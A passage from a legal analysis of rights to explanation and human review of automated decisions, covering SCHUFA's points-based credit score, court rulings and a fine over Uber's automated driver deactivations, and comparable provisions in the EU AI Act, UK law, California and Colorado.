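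SCHUFA argued that such explanations would expose a trade secret. In 2014 the Federal Court had accepted that the weighting could stay secret. This time it held that a blanket claim of secrecy is not enough, and it required the case-by-case balancing from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

The court held that the GDPR does not entitle anyone to an explanation of a score's *Aussagekraft* (informative value), because information about the scientific soundness of a scoring model goes beyond the right of access. An applicant can therefore learn that her recent move counted against her, and how heavily, but not whether people who have recently moved default more often.

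### The score that SCHUFA introduced in March 2026

By the time of the judgments, SCHUFA had begun to replace the scores in dispute. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a new score based on 12 criteria instead of the roughly 250 data points used in the old method. SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent credit score in the world. A person's score, from 100 to 999, is the sum of her points for the 12 criteria, and SCHUFA publishes how many points each answer earns. Consumers can see their data and score in a free account, and for the first time the score they see is the same one companies see.

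The new score is gradually replacing the base score and six industry scores. About a quarter of the companies that used the industry scores had switched by March 2026, and SCHUFA will offer the old scores alongside the new one until the end of 2028. If a company refuses someone based on an old score, the October judgments are still that person's best route to an explanation.

An invented applicant shows how the new score works. She has never missed a payment and has had the same current account, with an overdraft, for 21 years. Two years ago she took out an instalment loan, which has seven years left. She has no credit card and no mortgage. According to SCHUFA's records, she moved house eight months ago.

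| Criterion | Possible points | Her record | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | none | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 21 years | 69 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | no card | 24 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 8 months | 6 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | no credit line | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | none | 117 |
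| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | one | 99 |
| New instalment loans, past 12 months | 0–66 | none | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | 7 years | 0 |
| Loan status | 0–19 | loan still open | 0 |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | none | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | done | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **719** |

She is 280 points short of the maximum, and she can work out by subtraction where she lost them: 88 for her address, 61 for the remaining term of her loan, 57 for having no credit card, 55 for having no mortgage and 19 for the open loan.

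A feature attribution tool could add nothing to this explanation. In a plain sum, each criterion contributes the same number of points regardless of the order in which the criteria are added, so Shapley values calculated against a perfect record would be exactly the five losses above. The explanation is also faithful to the model, provided that SCHUFA really uses the published table, because it is the calculation itself.

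She can also work out counterfactuals by hand. If she paid off her loan, she would gain 61 points for the remaining term and 19 for the loan status, which would bring her to 799. She has to be careful, since one event can change several rows. A new credit card is a poor way to recover points, because SCHUFA gives 24 points for having no card, none for a card in its first six months and only 23 once the card is a year old. Applying for one could also lose her points for account and card inquiries.

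SCHUFA says that the new score is still highly accurate despite its simplicity, and that tests by its corporate customers confirmed this. Huertas nevertheless advises lenders to check whether 12 criteria are enough for their purposes. According to SCHUFA, 83 percent of consumers stayed in the same score class after the change, while 9 percent moved up and 8 percent moved down.

### Whether the data are right

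Suppose that the applicant has lived at her address for 16 years and SCHUFA's date is wrong. She should have 75 points for that criterion instead of 6, and 788 in total. That would put her in the top class that Expatica lists, which starts at 776. She can see from the table how many points the error took off, but she can spot the error only because she knows when she moved in.

Correcting it may be harder. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, includes one consumer's complaint about this same criterion. SCHUFA did not say where its date came from and would change it only if the consumer supplied a certificate of residence, for which the authorities charge a fee. The federation selected striking cases from its advice centres between March and May 2026, so they do not show how often this happens.

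The applicant could also reach the top class by paying off her loan. That would be sound advice on recourse, but it would not correct SCHUFA's mistake about the date.

Other errors concern payment defaults, which carry the most points. Jäger mentions mistaken identity, debts that a creditor never reported as settled, and invoices that a customer was disputing with a shop. While a default is open, SCHUFA does not calculate a score and only tells the company that the default exists, so someone who disputes the entry has no points to add up.

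After the person pays, SCHUFA generally keeps the default on file for three years. An applicant who settled a default at least two years ago gets 152 points, compared with 264 for a clean record, so keeping the entry can lower the score by 112 points, more than the entire address criterion is worth. The Federal Court has dealt separately with how long SCHUFA may keep such entries. heise online's *Credit data storage* reports that the permitted period depends on the source of the information and possibly on special circumstances. An applicant could not learn from any points table whether an entry should already have been deleted.

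### Whether the points are justified

The applicant may accept every entry and still ask why 20 years at one address should be worth 94 points. SCHUFA says that people who have lived somewhere only briefly are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties. That may well be true, but the table doesn't include the default rates she would need to check it, and after the October judgments she cannot demand them under the GDPR.

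Most of the complaints that vzbv collected are of this kind. One person asked what a flat had to do with finances. Another had more than €300,000 in available funds, no debts and a score of 695. A 22-year-old objected that SCHUFA was treating the ordinary circumstances of young people as risks. SCHUFA says that age is not a criterion, but earning the full 81 points requires having had a credit card for 15 years, which no 22-year-old has. SCHUFA replies that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are in its "good" or "outstanding" classes. Neither point settles whether the weights are fair, since a criterion can predict defaults and still disadvantage young people.

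The right to have data corrected may not give an applicant a legal ground to challenge the points themselves. A regional court in Bavaria held that a score is a value judgment and therefore cannot be "incorrect" (LG Landshut, 2025). On that view, SCHUFA may have to correct the date of her move, but she cannot use the same right to challenge the 94 points.

Legislation could provide a ground for contesting SCHUFA's use of the length of time a person has lived at an address. A new provision on scoring, § 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. The February 2026 draft included a ban on using address data, without exceptions, and Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, objected to it. If a ban of that kind covers length of time at an address, the criterion is unlawful even if SCHUFA adds up the points correctly.

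### Who can change the result

The two firms' roles also remain separate after the reform. SCHUFA can correct an entry and recalculate the score, but only the bank can grant the loan. The table does not show what score the bank requires, or how much the score mattered compared with her income. Huertas advises lenders that they must be able to show they genuinely reviewed the individual case if a customer challenges a refusal based mainly on a score. One consumer in vzbv's report said they had asked SCHUFA for a review instead, and that it replied only that the score was correct and no change was possible.

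## Drivers cut off by software: Uber and the duty of human review

Uber shut four drivers out of its app after accusing them of fraud, and told them the decision was final. In one respect they were better placed than someone with a bad SCHUFA score, because a single company had run the software and made the decision, and could reverse it. But Uber would not reopen their cases. It maintained that its employees had already reviewed each one, and the Amsterdam courts had to decide whether that review was real.

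### Two courts and the same account of the review

The App Drivers & Couriers Union and a campaign group, Worker Info Exchange, supported the four drivers, who worked in Britain and Portugal. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber sent each driver a message that it had deactivated their account for fraud. Only one of the messages described the behaviour in question.

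The drivers complained under the GDPR that software alone had ended their work, which Article 22 restricts, and that Uber had given them no chance to express a view or contest the decision. They also complained that Uber had refused to explain the logic involved, which they said Article 15 required it to do. In two linked cases, drivers asked Uber and its rival Ola Cabs for their personal data and for information on how the companies matched passengers with drivers, set fares and calculated fraud scores.

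Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud, using dozens of rules, and that two members of a risk team in Kraków then investigated. Internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's signal before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that Uber said both employees had to agree before it deactivated an account, and that the court considered this meaningful human intervention.

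A month later the same court ordered Uber to reinstate a different group of drivers. Uber had not appeared in court to defend itself, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*, so that judgment is weak evidence about the review.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the March ruling for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown the Kraków team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court as saying that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge these employees had. Uber also had not explained how they influenced the decisions, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team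 spoke to a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation.

The District Court relied on the procedure that Uber described, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence of how Uber had carried it out. The Court of Appeal's approach is surely better, because only Uber knew what happened in Kraków, and any company can write a protocol that tells its staff to use their own judgment.

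The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which the court thought made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible. It makes sense to look for an interview, since it can give a reviewer information the software lacked. But it is weak evidence, because the interviewer may have had no power to overrule the software.

### The price of a real reviewer

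The three successful drivers also won their claim to an explanation. Uber had to tell them which factors it had taken into account and how it weighted them "at an aggregate level". The information had to be complete enough for them to understand the reasons for the decisions. The court rejected the companies' trade-secret defence because they had refused to disclose anything. Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the court considered this refusal disproportionate to the harm that unexplained dismissals cause.

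The interviewed driver lost this claim too. The court held that the duty to explain the logic covers only solely automated decisions, so a genuine human review takes a decision outside Article 22 and also ends the right to learn what the software contributed. Metikoš (2023) criticised this reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. The GDPR requires information "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22, which does not rule out requiring it for others. In 2020, the Austrian data protection authority granted such a request for a decision that was not solely automated.

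The court's reading is defensible on the text, but its results are awkward. A reviewer may be influenced by a fraud signal even while using independent judgment, and the driver then needs to know about the signal as much as if the software had decided alone. The reading also lets a company avoid both duties by holding one interview.

After the ruling, Uber sent two of the three drivers more information about its human review but nothing about the automated signals that had triggered it. On 5 October 2023 the District Court held that this did not comply with the ruling. By then Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. According to the union's own account, ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had again tried to argue that the decisions were not automated.

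### One fraud signal, worked through

The court did accept Uber's explanation for the remaining driver, which TechCrunch's report *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023) describes. An automated rule used the number of cancelled rides that had earned him a cancellation fee, the number of rides he had performed, and the ratio between the two in a given period. He had collected a disproportionate number of fees in a short time, so the rule flagged possible fraud. He wanted to know the threshold, but the judge allowed Uber to withhold it, accepting that drivers could otherwise easily cheat up to just below the limit.

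A hypothetical driver completes 40 trips in one week and collects a fee for 20 cancelled ones, a ratio of 0.5. The software flags any ratio above 0.3, but he doesn't know the threshold. He says 14 of the 20 passengers never reached him because the app had sent them to the wrong side of a railway station.

Suppose that Uber gives him a feature attribution, comparing him with a typical driver who completes 80 trips and collects 4 fees, a ratio of 0.05. The gap to explain is 0.45. Because the rule divides one number by another, the effect of each input depends on which one changes first:

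- If the fees change first, they raise the ratio from 0.05 to 0.25, and the trips then raise it to 0.5.
- If the trips change first, they raise it from 0.05 to 0.10, and the fees then raise it to 0.5.

The fees therefore add 0.20 in one order and 0.40 in the other, and their Shapley value is the average, 0.30. The trips add 0.25 or 0.05, which averages 0.15. He learns that the fees counted for twice as much as his low number of trips. This describes the rule accurately but barely helps him. The rule has no input for why a passenger did not turn up, so a driver who had faked all 20 cancellations would get the same numbers.

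| What he needs | What he could do with it | Could an attribution supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 cancelled trips, with times, places and recorded reasons | Find the station pick-ups and any wrong entries | No, this takes Uber's trip records |
| The signal: suspected cancellation-fee fraud, and when it arose | Know which accusation to answer | No |
| The inputs to the rule and their effect | See that the fees mattered most | Yes, once he knows what the inputs are |
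| The threshold | Check whether his corrected ratio is below it | No, though a counterfactual could reveal it |
| Uber's definition of fraud | Argue that a missed passenger is not fraud | No |
| Other evidence the reviewers used | Rebut it | No |

Without the station pick-ups he has 6 fees for 40 trips, a ratio of 0.15. That is well below the threshold, but he cannot argue this because he does not know the threshold. Uber could reveal it with a counterfactual. If the company wrote that 12 fees instead of 20 would not have triggered the signal, he could divide 12 by 40 and get 0.3. The EU's Court of Justice suggested providing this kind of information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but it is also what Uber has most reason to hide here. Since that judgment, the company no longer decides alone whether the threshold stays secret.

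A reviewer inside Uber already knows the threshold and could run the rule again without the 14 trips. Secrecy about the rule therefore makes the reviewer more important, provided that the driver can see the trips and say what is wrong with them. The reviewer would also have to accept that exceeding the threshold is only a reason for suspicion, because an honest driver could be well above 0.3.

The real driver had a sufficient explanation by October 2023, but the courts had still not examined whether Uber was right to treat him as a fraudster.

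### Reviewers who agree with the software

The Court of Appeal's doubts about the Kraków team fit a well-known finding in psychology called automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid when one should check it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had people perform a simulated flight task, some with the help of a very reliable but imperfect computer. People with the computer missed events when it failed to alert them, and followed its wrong advice when fully reliable instruments in front of them showed otherwise. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

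But human reviewers do not always defer to software. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline with the help of a computed risk score. Some of the displayed scores were wrong, and staff were less likely to follow these than the correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval.

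This second study is closer to Uber's situation because it involved real staff and real decisions. But the hotline staff also knew what the caller had reported, which probably helped them notice when a score made no sense. A fraud reviewer who sees only the signal and the trip counts behind it has no such check, so not talking to the driver matters much more in the Uber case. The invented driver's best evidence is about a railway station, and the reviewer will hear about it only by asking him.

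Uber's two-person rule may also protect drivers less than it appears to. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30 percent of false signals. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm a false signal only 9 percent of the time. But if they make the same mistakes, for example because both trust the software, the figure stays close to 30 percent. A company could make shared mistakes less likely by having one reviewer assess the trips before seeing the signal.

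The rate at which reviewers reverse the software's decisions is useful evidence, but hard to interpret alone. Two reversals in 1,000 cases could mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewers rarely check its decisions. The company could find out by adding cases it knows to be false alarms. If 50 of the 1,000 cases were false alarms and the reviewers reversed only two, they missed at least 48, and a court would have good grounds to call the review a formality.

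The reviewer also needs the authority to restore the account and enough time to read the file. European data protection authorities had asked in their guidelines for reviewers with authority and competence, and the United Kingdom has since put its own definition of human involvement into statute. Time gets less attention than it should. A reviewer with a few minutes per case can do little more than confirm that the ratio is above the limit, which the software had already established.

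### The €825 million fine

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber in August 2026 for automated decisions that, in its view, nobody had reviewed. The European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, traces the case to complaints by 171 French drivers. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, took the complaints to the French regulator, which passed the case to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

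The authority examined events between 2018 and 2022 and found that Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers who were suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and had permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking detours to raise the fare, and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. The authority found a breach of Article 22, because software alone had made these decisions, and of Article 13, because Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR. Uber has since stopped these practices.

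Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company calls the fine disproportionate and says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also says that it never automated a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings. Uber says its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*).

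The dispute about permanent deactivations is factual, and the records should settle it. The argument about brief suspensions is about when a human must step in. In the Amsterdam litigation, Uber pointed to the people involved between the signal and the final decision. The authority looked at the block that came before their involvement. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's notice, explains that a blocked driver can no longer take rides or earn money. A later review may restore the account, but the driver has still lost the earnings from the days it was blocked. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

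Uber can fairly reply that some suspicions cannot wait for human review, such as a report that a driver is dangerous. That argument is weaker for low ratings, which build up over many trips and leave time for someone to look at them. For suspected fraud, its strength probably depends on how much money Uber could lose in the hours before a reviewer reads the file.

### Reasons on the day, a review within two weeks

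The text of the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, addresses most of these problems. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, who number about 43 million in the EU according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must give the people who oversee their systems the training and authority to override the systems' decisions, and must protect them from dismissal for doing so.

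Article 11 pairs an explanation with a review. It applies to decisions that an automated system has "taken or supported", so a platform cannot avoid explaining its software by adding a reviewer. The steps are:

1. The platform explains the decision without undue delay, and names a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts and reasons.
2. If it suspends or closes the account, or refuses payment, it gives written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
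3. The worker, or a representative, may ask for a review. The platform has to send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks of receiving the request.
4. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks, or offer compensation where it cannot.

If a platform suspended the invented driver on 1 March, it would have to give him written reasons that day. If he asked for a review on 5 March and sent his account of the railway station, it would have to reply by 19 March. The three successful drivers in Amsterdam waited years for a court to rule that Uber owed them reasons.

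Article 11 is much closer to a rule, in the sense used earlier, than to the GDPR's bare standard, but it is still mostly procedural. The platform reviews its own decision, and the reviewer can be the same person who made it. Even a well-written reply could just restate the signal behind the decision at greater length. Some self-employed drivers may instead fall under a 2019 EU regulation for businesses that sell through online platforms.

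Human review works better for suspensions than for fares. In 2023 the Court of Appeal treated Uber's pricing as a series of successive decisions that together affect drivers considerably, but no driver will request a review of every trip. The foundation WIE International has instead made a collective claim against Uber, summarised in its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*. It alleges that Uber sets pay and allocates rides without human involvement, in breach of Article 22. Economists it commissioned made a preliminary estimate that 48 percent of the drivers in a Dutch dataset had come to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. These are the claimant's figures, and the court has not yet tested them. A reviewer looking at one driver's complaint about one trip would not see a pattern of this kind.

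Most workers cannot use the Directive's procedure yet. A directive instructs governments to pass laws, and a driver generally cannot enforce it against a private company until they do. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and 23 of the 27 member states missed it, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted their laws by 1 December. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists with the other three. About half of the remaining states were debating bills. France was still drafting its law, so the French drivers whose complaints led to the fine must still rely on the GDPR.

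## Statutes that rewrite the two rights: the EU AI Act, the United Kingdom and California

The Uber driver who had been interviewed lost his claim to an explanation because a person had taken part in the decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 would give someone in his position a right to an explanation anyway, but no right to have the decision reviewed. The United Kingdom, by contrast, has let organisations automate most decisions since February 2026, as long as people can contest them. California lets a business offer people either a way to opt out of automation or a way to appeal.

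| | EU AI Act, Article 86 | UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, even if a human took part | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A significant decision made by technology without human involvement |
| Who owes the duty | The deployer | The controller | The business using the technology |
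| What to explain | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | "Information about" the decision | How the system works; on request, its logic and how its output affected this person |
| Right to challenge | No | Yes, with human intervention | Only if the business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out |
| Time to answer | None stated | None stated in these articles | 45 days, extendable to 90 |
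| Start | Formally 2 August 2026, in effect 2 December 2027 | 5 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### An explanation despite a human reviewer

Under *Article 86* of the EU AI Act (official text on the AI Act Service Desk), a person can claim an explanation when a deployer has made a decision about her based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants, manage workers or help decide on public benefits. Article 86 covers everything in the annex except critical infrastructure systems.

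The deployer then owes her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Suppose a scoring system gives a loan applicant 540 points, and the bank's loan officer refuses anyone under 600 who has no savings. The bank would have to tell her both what part the score played and that her lack of savings mattered.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that the GDPR's rule on automated decisions does not cover a loan refusal by a bank employee who follows an AI system's recommendation but does not merely rubber-stamp it. Article 86 of the AI Act can cover such a decision, and this is its main contribution. Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where EU law does not already provide it, and since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the GDPR clearly provides a right to an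 explanation of solely automated decisions. An AlgoSoc opinion piece written shortly before the Act's adoption foresaw this overlap. It called the new right's added value questionable for anyone who already found a right to an explanation in the GDPR, but still thought the right could be useful.

It is less clear how much the system must have influenced the decision. Recital 171, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* reproduces, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. If courts adopt that test, the applicant will have the same problem as SCHUFA's claimants, who had to show how much weight a bank gave to a score before anyone would explain the score. A presumption like the one the German Federal Court created would help her.

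The split between a credit bureau and a bank could cause trouble again. A bureau that runs a scoring system is a deployer, but the bank makes the decision and may receive only the score. The applicant would have to argue either that the bank uses the bureau's system or, following the EU court's reasoning in *SCHUFA Holding*, that the score is itself the bureau's decision. Either argument could succeed, but the article would be better if it covered this common arrangement.

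Article 86 contains no right to contest. The closest right in the same part of the Act, headed "Remedies", is a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. That authority can pursue a breach of the Act, but nothing requires the bank to reconsider the loan. Several member states had also yet to appoint authorities for some AI systems, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an overview by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum after the July 2026 amendments.

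An applicant can still use the explanation under other laws. If it shows that a debt figure was wrong, she can ask for a correction under the GDPR, and if it shows that her nationality counted, she may have a discrimination claim. If the figures are right and the officer judged her harshly, Article 86 gives her no remedy beyond the explanation.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

The answer depends on three provisions. The first is Article 113, under which the AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended that article to postpone sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The amendment does not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so Article 86 has formally applied since August.

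But the postponed sections include Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, a lender can argue that Article 86 has no high-risk systems to cover.

An applicant could reasonably reply that Annex III already names the systems, so she can identify one without Article 6. She could add that the amending regulation justifies the delay by citing missing technical standards and national authorities, but a bank does not need a technical standard to tell someone why it refused her. However, Article 6 also exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, so if Article 86 applied without it, people could demand explanations about those systems too.

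The third provision, the amended Article 111(2), means this argument mostly has no practical effect. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Any system in use in December 2026 was in service before the rules start in December 2027, so even an applicant who wins the argument about Article 6 will probably fail under Article 111(2). In effect, Article 86 does not apply until 2 December 2027.

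Some people may have to wait much longer for a right to an explanation. Read literally, Article 111(2) sets no end date on its exemption for private companies. A lender that buys a scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the market. Another lender could therefore install the same model in 2029 and also be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

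A court might resist this result, because the recital on the grace period is about providers and burdens such as certification, and explaining a decision to a refused applicant is a different kind of duty. But the wording favors the lender, since it exempts operators from "this Regulation" and not just from its technical requirements. Much may depend on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in its design. If it does, most lenders will lose the exemption fairly soon, since credit models need regular updating.

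Some organisations are preparing regardless. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual on Article 86, has a chapter on how to respond to requests for an explanation.

### The proposed change to Article 22

The postponement was part of a package that the European Commission presented in November 2025. Another part, also called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and is still a proposal.

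The Commission wanted to replace the right in Article 22 with a list of cases in which an organisation may take solely automated decisions. The list had the same three entries as the present exceptions (contract, law and consent), and the safeguards, including the right to contest, would have stayed. The Commission also wanted automation to be able to count as "necessary" for a contract even when a human could make the decision. For example, a bank could have relied on the contract exception to use software that decides on a loan in two seconds, even though an employee could do so in a day. On a strict reading of the present text, that automation is convenient for the bank but not necessary, because the employee could make the decision.

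The Council, which represents the member states, first dropped this change and then brought part of it back. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22 from an early compromise text. In April the Council's Presidency reinstated an amendment. Its explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026), says the new text kept the prohibition, the three exceptions and the reference to a right. The clarification about contracts moved to a recital, which says that automation need not be the only way to take the decision. Recitals are not binding, so this would give a bank only a good argument about interpretation.

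The EU's data protection regulators, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, had meanwhile given a joint opinion on the proposal. The Presidency cited this opinion for several changes in the April text, such as those on sensitive data in AI systems, but cited demands from several member states for the compromise on Article 22.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own but expects to in February 2027, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). *Data Privacy Ranking* (GDPR-OMNIBUS) counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by members of Parliament. Negotiations between the two institutions can begin only once Parliament has agreed its position, so Article 22 remains unchanged as of December 2026.

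The same proposal affects the 2019 regulation on online platforms, which may cover some self-employed drivers. That regulation requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict or suspend a business user and to run an internal complaints system. Both the Commission's proposal and the April compromise would end those two duties after 2032.

### The United Kingdom permits automation and keeps the safeguards

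After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D. A controller may now take solely automated decisions on almost any legal basis, including its legitimate interests. It no longer has to show that the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

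The old kind of restriction still applies to decisions that use special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin. These decisions require explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or a law. Controllers also may not automate significant decisions on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a new list of purposes such as preventing crime.

In exchange, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision without meaningful human involvement. The controller must:

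- give the person information about the decision
- let her make representations
- let her obtain human intervention
- let her contest the decision

This improves on the EU's GDPR in one respect. Article 22C applies even when a law authorises the decision, so a British claimant has the right to contest a refusal by either a bank or a government department.

The duty to explain is vaguer, because "information about" a decision could mean the reasons for it or only the fact that software made it. People can still use the right of access to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account but do not have to follow it. A court that cares about the right to contest should still reach the same conclusion, since someone who knows only that software refused her has little to contest. The articles also do not require an independent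 reviewer or set a deadline for the review.

The test is whether a human was meaningfully involved. Article 22A requires anyone applying this test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, gave more practical advice in its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the reform. It said reviewers should take an active part, have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and weigh other relevant factors. By that standard, Uber's reviewers would have needed to consider more than the fraud signal.

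Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful and which decisions count as significant. If a minister declared that a quick check by an employee was meaningful for some class of decisions, everyone affected would lose the right to contest those decisions without any change to the text of Article 22C.

If a loan officer genuinely considers a British applicant's score before refusing her, these articles do not apply, and the United Kingdom has no equivalent of Article 86. She is in the same position as the interviewed driver in Amsterdam.

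### California offers an appeal as an alternative

California's privacy regulator issued its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. Significant decisions are those about financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they define in unusual detail the human involvement that exempts a decision. The person involved must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

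Before using the technology, a business must tell people its purpose, how it works and what their rights are. Afterwards, a person may ask how the system processed her information and how the business used the output to make a decision about her. The business has 45 days to reply and can extend this to 90. It does not have to reveal trade secrets.

A person can also opt out of the technology in advance, unless an exception applies. The most important exception is for a business that instead lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must consider the information the person submits, and the business must explain how to appeal.

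The GDPR specifies none of this for its own right to contest. But in California the business decides whether to offer an appeal. If it offers the opt-out instead, someone who did not opt out because she did not expect to be refused has no right under these rules to have the refusal reconsidered. Most large businesses will probably prefer appeals, because they can then automate every case and review only the disputed ones.

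Some rejected job applicants may get neither, because another exception covers hiring systems that a business uses solely to assess how well someone would perform, if the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. They can still ask how the system reached its result, which leaves them in much the same position as someone relying on Article 86.

The rules also cover fewer decisions than the list suggests. They bind businesses above certain thresholds but not public agencies, so they do not help someone refused a state benefit. California's privacy act also largely exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers. Although lending is the first item on California's list, many people refused a bank loan will therefore have to rely on federal credit law.

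### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI statute combined the two rights more fully than any of these laws. If a high-risk system was a substantial factor in an adverse decision, the statute required the deployer to state the principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of the data. The deployer also had to let the person correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the start date from February to June 2026. They then appear to have replaced the statute in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law seems to keep an explanation, correction and some human review, but to drop broader duties to prevent discrimination. Anyone who receives an adverse decision in Colorado should check the text in force.

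### Permitting automation or prohibiting it by default

For an ordinary loan, the EU and UK approaches differ less than their wording suggests. An EU lender can usually rely on the contract exception and must then offer the same safeguards as a British one. The difference is larger for an organisation that has no contract with the person, such as a credit bureau, which needs another exception in the EU but can rely on its legitimate interests in the United Kingdom.

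Supporters of permitting automated decisions can argue that a prohibition with wide exceptions mostly produces paperwork. It encourages companies to add an employee who approves whatever the software recommends, or to collect consent through forms nobody reads. They can add that it treats human decisions as safer, though a tired loan officer may be less consistent than a scorecard. Businesses see the Council's caution as a missed opportunity. The Swedish business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the reform has taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

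Those who favour a prohibition reply that safeguards only help people who use them. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026) urged lawmakers in November not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification. Sarra's argument about inaction also applies here: a controller should not benefit from people's failure to object.

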